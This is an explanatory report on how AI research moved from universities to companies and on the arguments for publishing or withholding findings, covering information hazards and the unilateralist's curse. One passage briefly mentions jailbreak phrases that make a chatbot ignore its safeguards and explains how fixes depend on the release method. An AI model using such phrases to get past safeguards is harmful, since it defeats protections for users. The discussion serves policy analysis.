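# Universities, companies and the norms of AI research: publication, release and pausing

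## How AI research moved from universities to companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines able to do things people do by thinking, such as using language, recognising images or proving theorems. Universities and companies have both worked on it since its early days. Companies now build nearly all frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability of their time.

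Researchers' move from universities to companies matters because the two run research differently. Researchers everywhere have some research norms, which are shared expectations about what they ought to do, such as publishing their results, whether or not a rule requires it. Somebody also holds control rights over their work, meaning the authority to decide what they study, publish and release. Professors hold most of these rights themselves, while in a company the employer holds them. This difference shows most in decisions about whether to publish a finding, release a model, or stop or slow down a line of work.

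### From the university laboratory to the company payroll

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. A computer trains a network by running through examples and adjusting the strength of each connection (a parameter, or weight) until the network's answers improve. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1940s, and for long periods most of the field considered it a dead end. A few academics persisted, including Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal. But Yann LeCun did his best-known early work, on networks that read handwritten digits, at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and only later became a professor at New York University. According to Eastwood's *Study*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, AI research was split fairly evenly between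 academia and industry until the early 2000s.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google bought their small company in March 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun at the end of that year to run a new AI laboratory. Others followed, including Zoubin Ghahramani, who went to Uber, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who went to Apple. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) mention both moves in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, which traces careers through 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. They found that researchers in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, were more likely than others to leave for industry, as were researchers whose papers were cited more.

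The professors who moved to companies could keep publishing. At the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, Google had 167 papers and Stanford, the next institution on the list, had 82. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that firms allow this because the chance to do basic research and publish it attracts talented people who want academic esteem, and because a very large firm can recover much of what it gives away, for instance by hiring engineers who learned their trade on its free tools. A firm that no longer needs to attract researchers this way can withdraw permission to publish, which a university cannot easily do to a professor.

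Money then widened the gap. Neural networks tend to improve with more data, parameters and computing power. Companies collect data while serving their users, and they can afford the computers. US government agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI research in 2021, as much as Google spent on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019. Eastwood takes that comparison from Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who assembled the standard figures on the shift in 2023. They found that industry's models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Industry's share of the ten largest models, measured by parameters, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

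In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Google, Meta, Anthropic and a number of Chinese companies were soon competing with OpenAI for customers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

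### How far the move has gone

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Academia alone produced one, companies and academia jointly produced five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Stanford HAI takes these counts from Epoch AI, a research group that picks notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. The 96% figure for the ten largest models is a different measure, so the lower 91.6% does not indicate a decline.

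Academia, however, wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, while industry wrote 11.5%, slightly less than government institutions. The number of industry papers among the year's hundred most cited in AI fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This could mean that companies are keeping their best work to themselves, or that academics are writing more of the papers that other academics cite, but the count alone cannot show which.

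Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, show much the same pattern. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) counts 12,520 papers in the main AI category of the preprint server arXiv for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 18,335 had only academic authors, 2,594 had only company authors and 7,441 had both. The affiliations of the remaining 16,462 were unclear, though a hand check of a small sample suggested that most were academic. Mixed papers were rarer than they would have been if authors had teamed up at random. University researchers have therefore produced much more work since ChatGPT, but mostly without a company partner or a frontier model of their own.

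New AI PhDs may be starting to shift slightly back towards universities. In the United States and Canada, the share going to industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. This was because universities hired more of them. Stanford HAI's figures show academia's intake rising from 79 to 145 over that period, while industry's rose from 280 to 288. In the wider workforce, companies still employ most AI researchers. A US Census study of 42,000 of them found that 68% worked in industry and reported a pay gap between the sectors.

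### Merton's norms, and what a company changes in each

Discussions of the norms of science usually start with *The Normative Structure of Science*, an essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942). When he wrote it, Merton thought science was under attack and had to restate what it stood for. There was no code of conduct to quote, so he inferred four norms from what scientists commonly did and approved of, as *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos*, a BITSS guide for researchers, explains.

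*Communality* (Merton's own word was "communism") means that findings belong to the whole scientific community and the discoverer gets only the credit. Of Merton's norms, this is the one that companies most directly disturb, because their returns usually depend on having something that their competitors lack. They protect it with patents, trade secrets, and committees that vet papers before submission. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. But companies have also given away valuable work, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, the software on which much academic AI research now runs.

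*Universalism* means judging a claim by the same impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Conference reviewers can do this when company scientists submit a paper. It is harder when a company announces a result in its own report or at a product launch, because readers who cannot inspect the data or the model must rely largely on the company's reputation, which under universalism should not affect their judgment.

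*Disinterestedness* means that profit and ideology should not distort results. Merton thought that checks by expert colleagues, rather than unselfishness, would keep scientists from distorting their work, because doing so would not benefit them. A company has a direct stake in findings about its own products and also employs the people who might make unfavorable ones. Academics have stakes too, in grants, promotion, patents and consulting fees, but a university does not usually lose sales when one of its professors finds a fault in a commercial system.

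*Organised scepticism* means that the community does not accept a claim until it has tested it. Testing requires access and, in AI, often equipment. Thompson, quoted by Eastwood, gives the example of auditing a company's model for fairness. One way to do this is to build a different model for comparison, which requires resources that most academics do not have. A company's own staff can test the model far more thoroughly than outsiders can, but they report to the management that wants to sell it.

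According to critics, universities never lived up to these norms very well. Aviles and Vertesi (2026) recount that sociologists attacked the four norms as a description of real science from the 1970s onwards, after going into laboratories and finding scientists who were secretive about their findings and devoted to preserving their own ideas. The norms remain useful as a standard, but the move to industry does not explain the whole difference between an actual company and an ideal university.

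### Who directs the work: a model of control rights

Economists have usually justified university research by saying that firms cannot capture the full value of basic discoveries and so invest too little in them. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) offer a different reason, based on control rights. In their model, a university is essentially a promise to let scientists choose their own projects and methods. A firm cannot credibly make that promise, because its owner keeps the power to overrule the scientists and will use it when doing so is profitable.

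In the model, an idea must pass through several stages to become a product worth V, and failure at any stage means there is no product. At each stage a scientist can take a practical route, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative route, which the scientist may enjoy more but does nothing for the product. A scientist who is free to choose prefers the practical route with probability α. A firm can make its scientists take the practical route every time, but a scientist who would have preferred the alternative then bears a personal cost z. Nobody knows in advance which route a scientist will prefer, so scientists ask the firm for the university wage plus the average cost, (1 − α)z.

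Write w_p for the private wage and w_a for the academic one. At the last stage, a firm with one scientist can expect pV − w_p, and a university can expect αpV − w_a. The firm therefore does better when

(1 − α)pV > w_p − w_a.

The left side is the extra value from being able to direct the scientist, and the right side is the extra wage cost of doing so. Because the wage gap equals (1 − α)z, the condition simplifies to pV > z. The same condition applies to earlier stages, with V replaced by the value of reaching the next stage.

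Suppose that a free scientist would take the practical route 60% of the time, that the route succeeds with probability 0.5, and that the firm must pay a premium of 1. If reaching the next stage is worth 3, direction adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6. That is less than the premium, so the work belongs in the university. If the next stage is worth 10, direction adds 2 and the work belongs in the firm. The break-even value is 5. (A premium of 1 implies a personal cost z of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the short form of the condition agrees.)

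Early stages of research are worth little because so much can still go wrong. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if it passes ten stages. If the chance of getting through the last nine is one in a thousand, success at the first is worth only about $10 million. The difference between a $100,000 scientist and a $200,000 scientist then begins to matter. So research should start in universities and move to firms as it nears the market. In the model, it is never best for research to move back to universities.

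A line of research can also move to companies too soon. In one of the paper's numerical examples, which allows several scientists to work on each stage, the best policy keeps the first three of eight stages in academia and gives the research a 7.8% chance of reaching the market. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4%, because at private-sector wages the firm hires too few people for the early work. This risk also exists in practice. The Bayh-Dole Act, an American law of 1980, gave universities the right to patent and commercialise discoveries from government-funded research, and the yearly number of patents going to university scientists rose from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998.

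The second drawback is that a firm can miss a new line of research, which the alternative route sometimes opens up. If that line is long, it will look unprofitable at private wages, and the firm will keep everyone on the original task. A university will let some researchers explore, and occasionally one of them finds something.

The model correctly predicts the direction of the move in AI. The value of the next stage rose sharply after 2012, and again after ChatGPT, and the research went to firms. But in the model, university and company scientists who take the same route are equally likely to succeed, whereas in AI the company scientists have far more computers. If the practical route in the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.5 in the firm but only 0.1 in the university, the firm's advantage before wages for a stage worth 3 is 0.5 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.32, which exceeds the premium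 of 1. The break-even value falls from 5 to about 2.3. Early work that would belong in a university under the original assumptions now goes to the firm because the university cannot run the experiment. To that extent, the move reflects a shortage of equipment, which public spending could ease, and is not evidence of an efficient division of labour.

Thompson doubts that AI research can be divided neatly between universities and companies. In pharmaceuticals, academics can look for drug targets at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. But a new version of a chatbot builds on the whole existing model, so it is hard to separate out a part for a university to work on.

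The wage evidence behind the model comes from a 2004 analysis by Scott Stern of biologists who had just finished their PhDs and held several job offers. Jobs that offered research freedom or encouraged publishing paid roughly 20–30% less. AI salaries also reflect competition for scarce skills, so the gap between company and university pay does not measure how much pay researchers give up for freedom.

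For this report, the model's largest omission is harm to third parties, because V counts only what the product will sell for. Suppose that a stage worth 10 to the firm would also, if it succeeded, do 8 worth of damage to people who have no say. Its value to society is then 2, so direction adds only 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the firm's premium of 1. The firm still goes ahead, because it gains 2 from direction for that premium. Moving the work to a university would not by itself prevent this harm, since the free scientist in the model chooses by interest rather than safety, and a success there would do the same damage.

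The model has two further gaps that matter for AI. The firm in the model has exclusive rights to its idea, whereas several AI companies are pursuing much the same idea, and each has to consider what the others will do if it waits. Academics in the model also publish everything they do not sell, so it leaves out scientists who withhold a result because it looks dangerous.

### Researchers and laboratories in between

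Many researchers hold a university post and a company post at once, so the sectors are less separate than the model suggests. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 such people in AI, with 77,847 papers in total, and studied how company involvement affects a scientist's work. Papers with company involvement at the top AI conferences had 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for papers without it. Most of that difference arises because companies recruit the stronger researchers. Comparing papers that the same person wrote with a university team and with a company team removes much of this effect, and the company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method.

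In Yue's explanation, a company gives researchers resources but also imposes constraints. Hinton's work on distillation, a way of training a small model to reproduce what a large one does, shows how the resources can help. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea almost a decade earlier. Hinton's team at Google, which had the company's computers and its speech and image data, extended the method to neural networks and showed that it worked at scale. Google wanted smaller models that could run on phones, so the company's interest and the scientific interest coincided. A conference rejected the team's paper, which had over 14,000 citations by May 2023. The constraints affected the choice of subject. With company involvement, the same researchers did more work on engineering and language processing and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics.

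People who leave the university altogether may fare differently. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched researchers who moved to industry with similar ones who stayed, and found that the movers' citations rose at first, then declined the longer they remained in industry. Citations measure attention, not merit, and the decline could as easily come from publishing less as from doing worse work. The two results are compatible, since a scientist with both a university and a company post can use the company's computers and still pursue research the company does not want.

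Company money also reaches professors who stay at universities. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Some authors will have left out their funders, so the true share is probably higher. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of all the papers between 2018 and 2022. Any funder can attach a funding condition, a rule that binds researchers only because they or their institution take the money. A professor with a company grant may therefore have less freedom to publish than their job title suggests.

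Nonprofit laboratories have no shareholders, but they still have to pay for computers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, saying it aimed to work free from any need to generate a financial return. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with capped returns, which it said would let it invest faster in computing and staff. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has remained a nonprofit and works at a smaller scale. According to Stanford HAI, one of its Olmo models matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Good results are therefore possible on a modest budget, though the institute had only one model on the 2025 list.

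### Publishing, releasing and pausing are separate decisions

University researchers normally decide whether to publish a finding, such as a method, a measurement or a weakness in somebody's system, subject to any funding conditions. In a company, a manager or a committee decides.

Developers can release a model to different degrees. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and alter it. With an API, customers use the model through a connection to the developer's servers. They never hold a copy, and the developer can cut them off. API access was the most common arrangement in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. Universities now have so few frontier models that they seldom have to decide how to release one, so it is hard to say how careful they would be.

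A company's chief executive can order all of its scientists to pause their research, but cannot stop a competitor. A university president generally cannot order a pause, because academic freedom consists partly in denying presidents that power. A professor who decides to stop can speak only for one research group, and cannot stop a competitor either. However, the professor's livelihood does not depend on shipping the next model.

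A company that is open in one of these decisions may not be open in another. It can publish a method without releasing the model, or sell access to the model without publishing the method. It can also pause training of its next system and still publish what it learned from the last one. From the outside, a laboratory that withholds a result to protect its sales looks the same as one that withholds it to protect the public.

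## The case for open publication and the case for withholding

Since outsiders cannot easily tell those two laboratories apart, some people want publication to be the default everywhere, as it is in universities, with a reason given for every exception. Others think that people who build a dangerous system should be free to keep what they know about it secret. The disagreement is not simply between universities and companies. The best-known advocate of publication made his case while working for Meta, and much of the argument for secrecy comes from academics.

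### Whether unpublished work is science

In May 2024 Elon Musk recruited for his AI company, xAI, on X, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied with a sarcastic list of reasons not to join. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years, and LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk and Yann LeCun's social media feud highlights key differences* recounts how the quarrel began. Within days it had turned to what counts as science, and LeCun told another user that if work is not published, "it's definitely not science". Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*.

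LeCun argued that research is science only if it is correct and reproducible. Other people can establish that, he said, only if a publication describes the work in enough detail, reviewers check it, and enough people can read it that somebody tries to repeat it. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, a comparison of how university and company researchers publish papers and code, Houssard (2025) reads this as a restatement of Merton's norms. Two of them, communality and organised scepticism, are easy to recognise in it.

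The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk's side on this point. He objected that companies do a great deal of science, and that LeCun had confused publication with discovery. He is right that a chemist who finds a new reaction and never publishes it has still made a discovery. But the case for openness needs only a weaker claim than LeCun's, that outsiders have little reason to believe a result they cannot examine. For instance, Musk also said that Tesla's self-driving software no longer made much use of convolutional networks, the image-recognition method LeCun helped to invent. LeCun doubted that this was possible. Unless Tesla publishes the design, readers can only decide which man to trust.

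Marcus also complained that plenty of published work is poor science. Reviewers do accept weak papers, and they reject good ones, as they did Hinton's paper on distillation. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes attacks that reconstruct private data from a model's training updates. These attacks often work best when the model learns from one example at a time, so testing them that way makes them look more effective than they would otherwise. But readers can notice this because the papers state their test conditions, which a company can leave out of an announcement.

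LeCun also argued that without shared papers, technological progress "would slow to a crawl", and that nobody will build on the work of researchers who never publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a more qualified view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that if one laboratory chooses to share more than is profitable, research probably speeds up, because others do not have to rediscover its findings. If a rule makes every laboratory share, the effect is unclear, because a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself has less reason to fund research. It still has some reason to, since competitors take time to copy an idea and publishing helps with recruitment.

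Companies that publish little still read what others publish. Houssard cites scholars who suspect that firms maintain their academic ties partly to keep up with new knowledge, and others who find that AI research narrows to fewer methods when companies take part. If every laboratory published little, they would all have less research to draw on. But openness can also speed up progress, which people who fear advanced AI see as a drawback because it leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom thinks this effect is fairly weak, since a little more openness would change the speed of research only modestly.

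### Who finds the faults and who fixes them

A company that keeps its system secret prevents outsiders from finding faults in it and from making it more capable, but Bostrom suspects that the secrecy hinders safety more than capability. Developers get fairly objective feedback about what a system can do but can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe, so an outside view corrects more errors about safety. Outsiders also gain less than the company does from improving its product, and may therefore put more of their effort into safety. Bostrom makes an exception for a group that is already unusually careful, which could become less so by letting in people who care less.

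Outsiders do find many faults, but they repair fewer. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy and counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Security journals and conferences had 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences, while AI ones had 332 and 297. NeurIPS and three other leading AI conferences had more papers on defences than on attacks. These figures depend on which reviews are in the sample, because the most lopsided reviews were about a particular kind of attack and so cited papers on attacks.

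Zhang's explanation of the gap is more useful than the exact ratio. An attack is publishable if it breaks one version of one model, but a defence has to withstand attackers who adapt to it, without making the model slower or less accurate. Academics can often demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, whereas a working defence may require changes to the hardware or software of a commercial system. So published research warns a company about many attacks, but the company's own staff usually have to defend against them.

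The two views nearly agree on safety methods. Bostrom calls openness about them "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. A company that keeps a safety method to itself protects only its own users, and the public still faces the risk from every competitor that lacks the method. Staff who change jobs spread some methods, but only to the companies that hire them.

Companies nevertheless have reasons to keep their defences private, because rivals and attackers can learn how a system works from a published defence. Zhang cites researchers who reviewed ways of stealing a model and knew of no industry defences against several of them. Such defences may well exist, in which case academics are working on problems that companies have already solved, and a small company has to solve them again.

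Publishing a defence can also help attackers. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect such text. When the researchers ran Grover's articles through their own detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give this as one reason not to make detectors freely available. Sharing safety methods is therefore a good default, except for methods that attackers can test their output against.

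### Secrecy and power

The remaining, political argument for openness is that if only one company knows how to build a powerful system, it will have power over everybody else. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that even AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people feared concentrating the power to create advanced AI in few hands. When Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

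LeCun, who had by then left Meta, made a blunter version of the charge in November 2026 against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since 2019 so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning Arabic printing, though historians dispute parts of that story. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* also includes Amodei's statements on open models. Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He is concerned that developers can no longer monitor a model's use or withdraw it once they have released its weights.

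LeCun's charge is about motive, but a company can profit from a true warning, so motive alone does not settle whether a danger is real. Advocates of openness have interests too. Marcus remarked in 2024 that some of LeCun's statements were hard to understand except as those of a scientist on Meta's payroll.

Bostrom raises a more serious problem for the political argument, which is that if everybody has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers and data. Industry already has far more of both, so a published training method is most useful to a rival company and much less useful to a university that cannot afford to run it. Publishing methods makes it harder for one company to monopolise AI, but does less to give the public power over AI companies as a group.

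To hold a laboratory accountable, the public may need to know what its systems can do, what it plans to build and who makes its decisions. A laboratory can disclose these things without publishing its methods. Bostrom thinks openness about goals and governance is generally welcome, but he is less sure about capabilities, because news of a rival's progress can intensify the race. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are otherwise wary of publication, observe that outsiders rely partly on published research to know what laboratories are doing and to hold them accountable.

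OpenAI's chief executive offers access as another remedy for concentrated power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to resist the consolidation of power, to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and to ensure that AI laboratories do not make the key decisions alone. The principles do not mention publishing research. People with access can use a model and find some of its faults, but they cannot see how the company built it, and the company can change the terms of access.

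### When publication helps the attacker

OpenAI had discussed publication in its 2018 Charter, an earlier statement of principles. OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The passage does not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

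Bostrom had argued for this timing the year before. While dangerous AI is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes will probably have spread by other routes before it matters, so early openness does little harm. The laboratory can then stop publishing as the danger approaches. But a policy that the laboratory can reverse does not guarantee that it will share the benefits later, and that guarantee was one of the main attractions of openness.

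The case for withholding rests on information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. Almost any knowledge can help somebody do harm, so the decision to withhold should depend on whether publication would add more to harm than to protection. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication helps only those attackers who can use a finding but would not have discovered it themselves.

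Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a result. Ten could discover it alone and 60 could not follow the paper, so publishing it enables the other 30. If the researchers also release working code, 40 of the 60 may be able to use it, which raises the number enabled to 70. Releasing the trained model helps groups that could not afford to train one. Researchers can therefore reduce the hazard by publishing the idea and withholding the code, although others may then write and publish the code.

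Defenders also need a remedy that works and that they can afford to distribute. Software flaws usually have one, because the maker can often write a correction within weeks and users' computers install it automatically. This is why security researchers commonly warn the maker first and publish afterwards. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

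Many misuses of AI resemble a flaw in a physical lock, which is harder to fix than a flaw in software. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone and obtain money. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. A detector might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws.

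Some AI findings resemble software flaws. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, and the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix the flaw for everyone at once. If the model's weights are openly available, copies of the old version remain in use even after a fix. So the right policy on publishing a weakness depends partly on how the developer released the model.

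Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out most of the benefits of publication, including economic growth, scientific progress and better use of research money. They consider only deliberate misuse. A finding could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing. They say their analysis should be only one input to the decision.

Both sides have sometimes been too sure about the danger. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for holding back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later defended the full publication of his own team's model, arguing that such models were dangerous and defenders needed them. Either argument could be right, but someone who recommends publication in both cases is not letting the danger affect the decision. OpenAI overestimated the danger, and Altman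 now calls its worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

Researchers often defend publishing hazardous findings by saying that somebody else would soon have published them. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because, if every group follows it, the findings become public even when all the groups would prefer to keep them private. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sound advice for people setting a norm, but it is less helpful to a single researcher who knows that the rest of the field will not follow it, since by holding back the researcher would lose the credit and delay publication only slightly.

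### The pressure to publish first

Some people distrust universities with hazardous findings because academics are rewarded with credit for publishing. The studies that Houssard reviews show that universities and funders still judge researchers largely by their papers and citations. Prizes go to whoever was first. LeCun exaggerated when he told researchers who do not publish that they would "die bitter and forgotten", but he described the incentive fairly. A professor who withholds a dangerous result cannot easily prove to a hiring committee that the result exists.

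Company researchers also feel some of this pressure to publish, because papers help them find their next job. Their employers can pay them to stay silent, but wanting to be first to sell a product can make companies just as hasty. The academic incentive also has a benefit, because a professor can build a career on showing that a commercial system is unsafe, which few of the company's employees could do. The pressure to publish is therefore a reason to doubt academics' judgement about when to publish, but it is no reason to think that companies judge better overall.

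Scientific fields can change what they reward, or at least what they publish. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Universities could also use an embargo, the fixed delay that Google DeepMind has adopted for some of its papers, since researchers would still get credit, only later. Both measures are weaker in AI than in a field without preprints, because a researcher who dislikes a journal's decision can post the paper online the same day.

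### The unilateralist's curse

The last argument for withholding is that when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody in it is badly mistaken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the problem with the release of wild rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people there could have released rabbits, and nearly all of them chose not to, but a landowner named Thomas Austin did because he thought a few would do little harm.

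Suppose that several research groups have made the same hazardous finding, which nobody should publish. Each group has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish. It holds back with probability 1 − p. If the groups decide independently, all N of them hold back with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each group independently has a 1% chance of making the wrong decision, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9% with five groups (1 − 0.99^5) and 86.6% with 200 groups (1 − 0.99^200). The chance passes 50% at 69 groups, even though none of them is reckless.

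| Chance that each group publishes | 5 groups | 20 groups | 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | over 99.9% |
| 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row comes from how Bostrom and colleagues model mistakes. Each group's estimate of a finding's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the group publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error, each group has a 16% chance of publishing. For that chance to be as low as 1%, the harm has to be about 2.3 times the typical error. The reassuring figure for five groups therefore applies to plainly dangerous findings, while for findings whose danger is debatable, it is more likely than not that at least one of five groups will publish.

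The formula also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Researchers in one field read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the 200 groups fell into 20 clusters whose members always agreed, the chance of publication would be 18.2%. If all 200 always agreed, it would be 1%. So 87%, the figure for independent mistakes, is close to the worst case for this value of p. Shared opinions can still be dangerous, because if p is high for every group, nobody will object.

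The number of groups that have the finding also matters. If a discovery requires a frontier company's computers, five companies and no university may know it, and the companies can then keep it secret by not publishing. But 200 university groups may also know a discovery that needs only a good idea and a modest computer. If each of the 205 groups decides independently and has a 1% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 87.3%. If the companies promise never to publish, it falls to 86.6%. The argument from numbers therefore supports company secrecy only for findings that universities could not make themselves.

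Another remedy, besides having fewer groups, is for each group to become more reluctant to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose enough reluctance that someone acts about as often as they should. Researchers could share their reasoning, defer to a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where typical values and typical errors are both of size 1, a member of a pair should act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent, since people who know how fallible they are can allow for it. The adjustment would have to be large, though. For 200 groups to be as safe as five, each would need to cut its chance of a mistake from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000.

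The same arithmetic also supports having many groups. Suppose a finding is useful and each group has an 80% chance of keeping it private, whether from excess caution or for profit. With five groups, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.8^5, or 33%. With 200, it is practically zero. A field with few laboratories is less likely to publish hazardous findings but also less likely to publish useful ones, so we cannot judge which policy is better from the number of groups without knowing how many findings are hazardous.

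History complicates the argument further. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that when they test their principle against the past, it is not clear that following it would have done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to them, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the rebels who turned out to be right and forget the others. They also suggest that scientists were once too deferential to authority, so the curse helpfully pushed the other way, but that modern scientists are not. That is plausible, but they don't count the good and bad cases.

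### What rivalry does to the argument

The model behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good and disagrees only about what that is. AI companies also want to beat each other, and one that gains customers or recruits by announcing a result will judge it more favourably than a neutral observer would. If this bias raises each company's chance of publishing a hazard from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of five companies does so is 22.6%, compared with 18.1% for 200 universities at 0.1% each. Which sector is safer therefore depends on both the number of institutions and each one's chance of publishing a hazard, and the curse concerns only the first.

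Rival companies also find it hard to agree to withhold a finding, because they must first tell each other what it is, and any of them could then use it. A company can also leave a dangerous method unpublished but build it into a product, and competitors may work out the method from that. The lack of a publication is therefore weak evidence that a method is still secret.

Joint restraint faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues note that any single member can spoil a plan that needs everybody's cooperation. If each of five companies independently has a 20% chance of refusing to join an agreement, the agreement fails with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. An agreement among two hundred groups would be much more likely to fail at the same refusal rate, but even with five companies, nobody can take cooperation for granted.

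Bostrom also gives an argument for secrecy based on rivalry between laboratories rather than the threat of attackers. When laboratories share their methods, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a company has built a very capable system and needs six more months to make it safe. If its nearest competitor is nine months behind, the company can do the work and stay ahead. If openness has cut the gap to two months, pausing to do that work will give the lead to a competitor that may be less careful. A company can also more easily accept a safety measure that slows its system when nobody is close behind.

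This argument holds only if the leader uses its advantage for safety, and a company with nine months to spare could use them to make its system more capable instead. Openness may even reduce the urge to race. Bostrom suggests that competitors who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to put speed before safety, and a habit of sharing could help create that expectation.

Even if a finding should stay secret, its builder is not necessarily the right one to decide that. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could each carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect do not. They leave open whether a vote should include only the people able to act or everyone the action would affect. The view that builders should be free to withhold gives the decision to builders alone, but most of its premises would equally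 support giving it to a well-informed outside body.

### The facts that divide the two views

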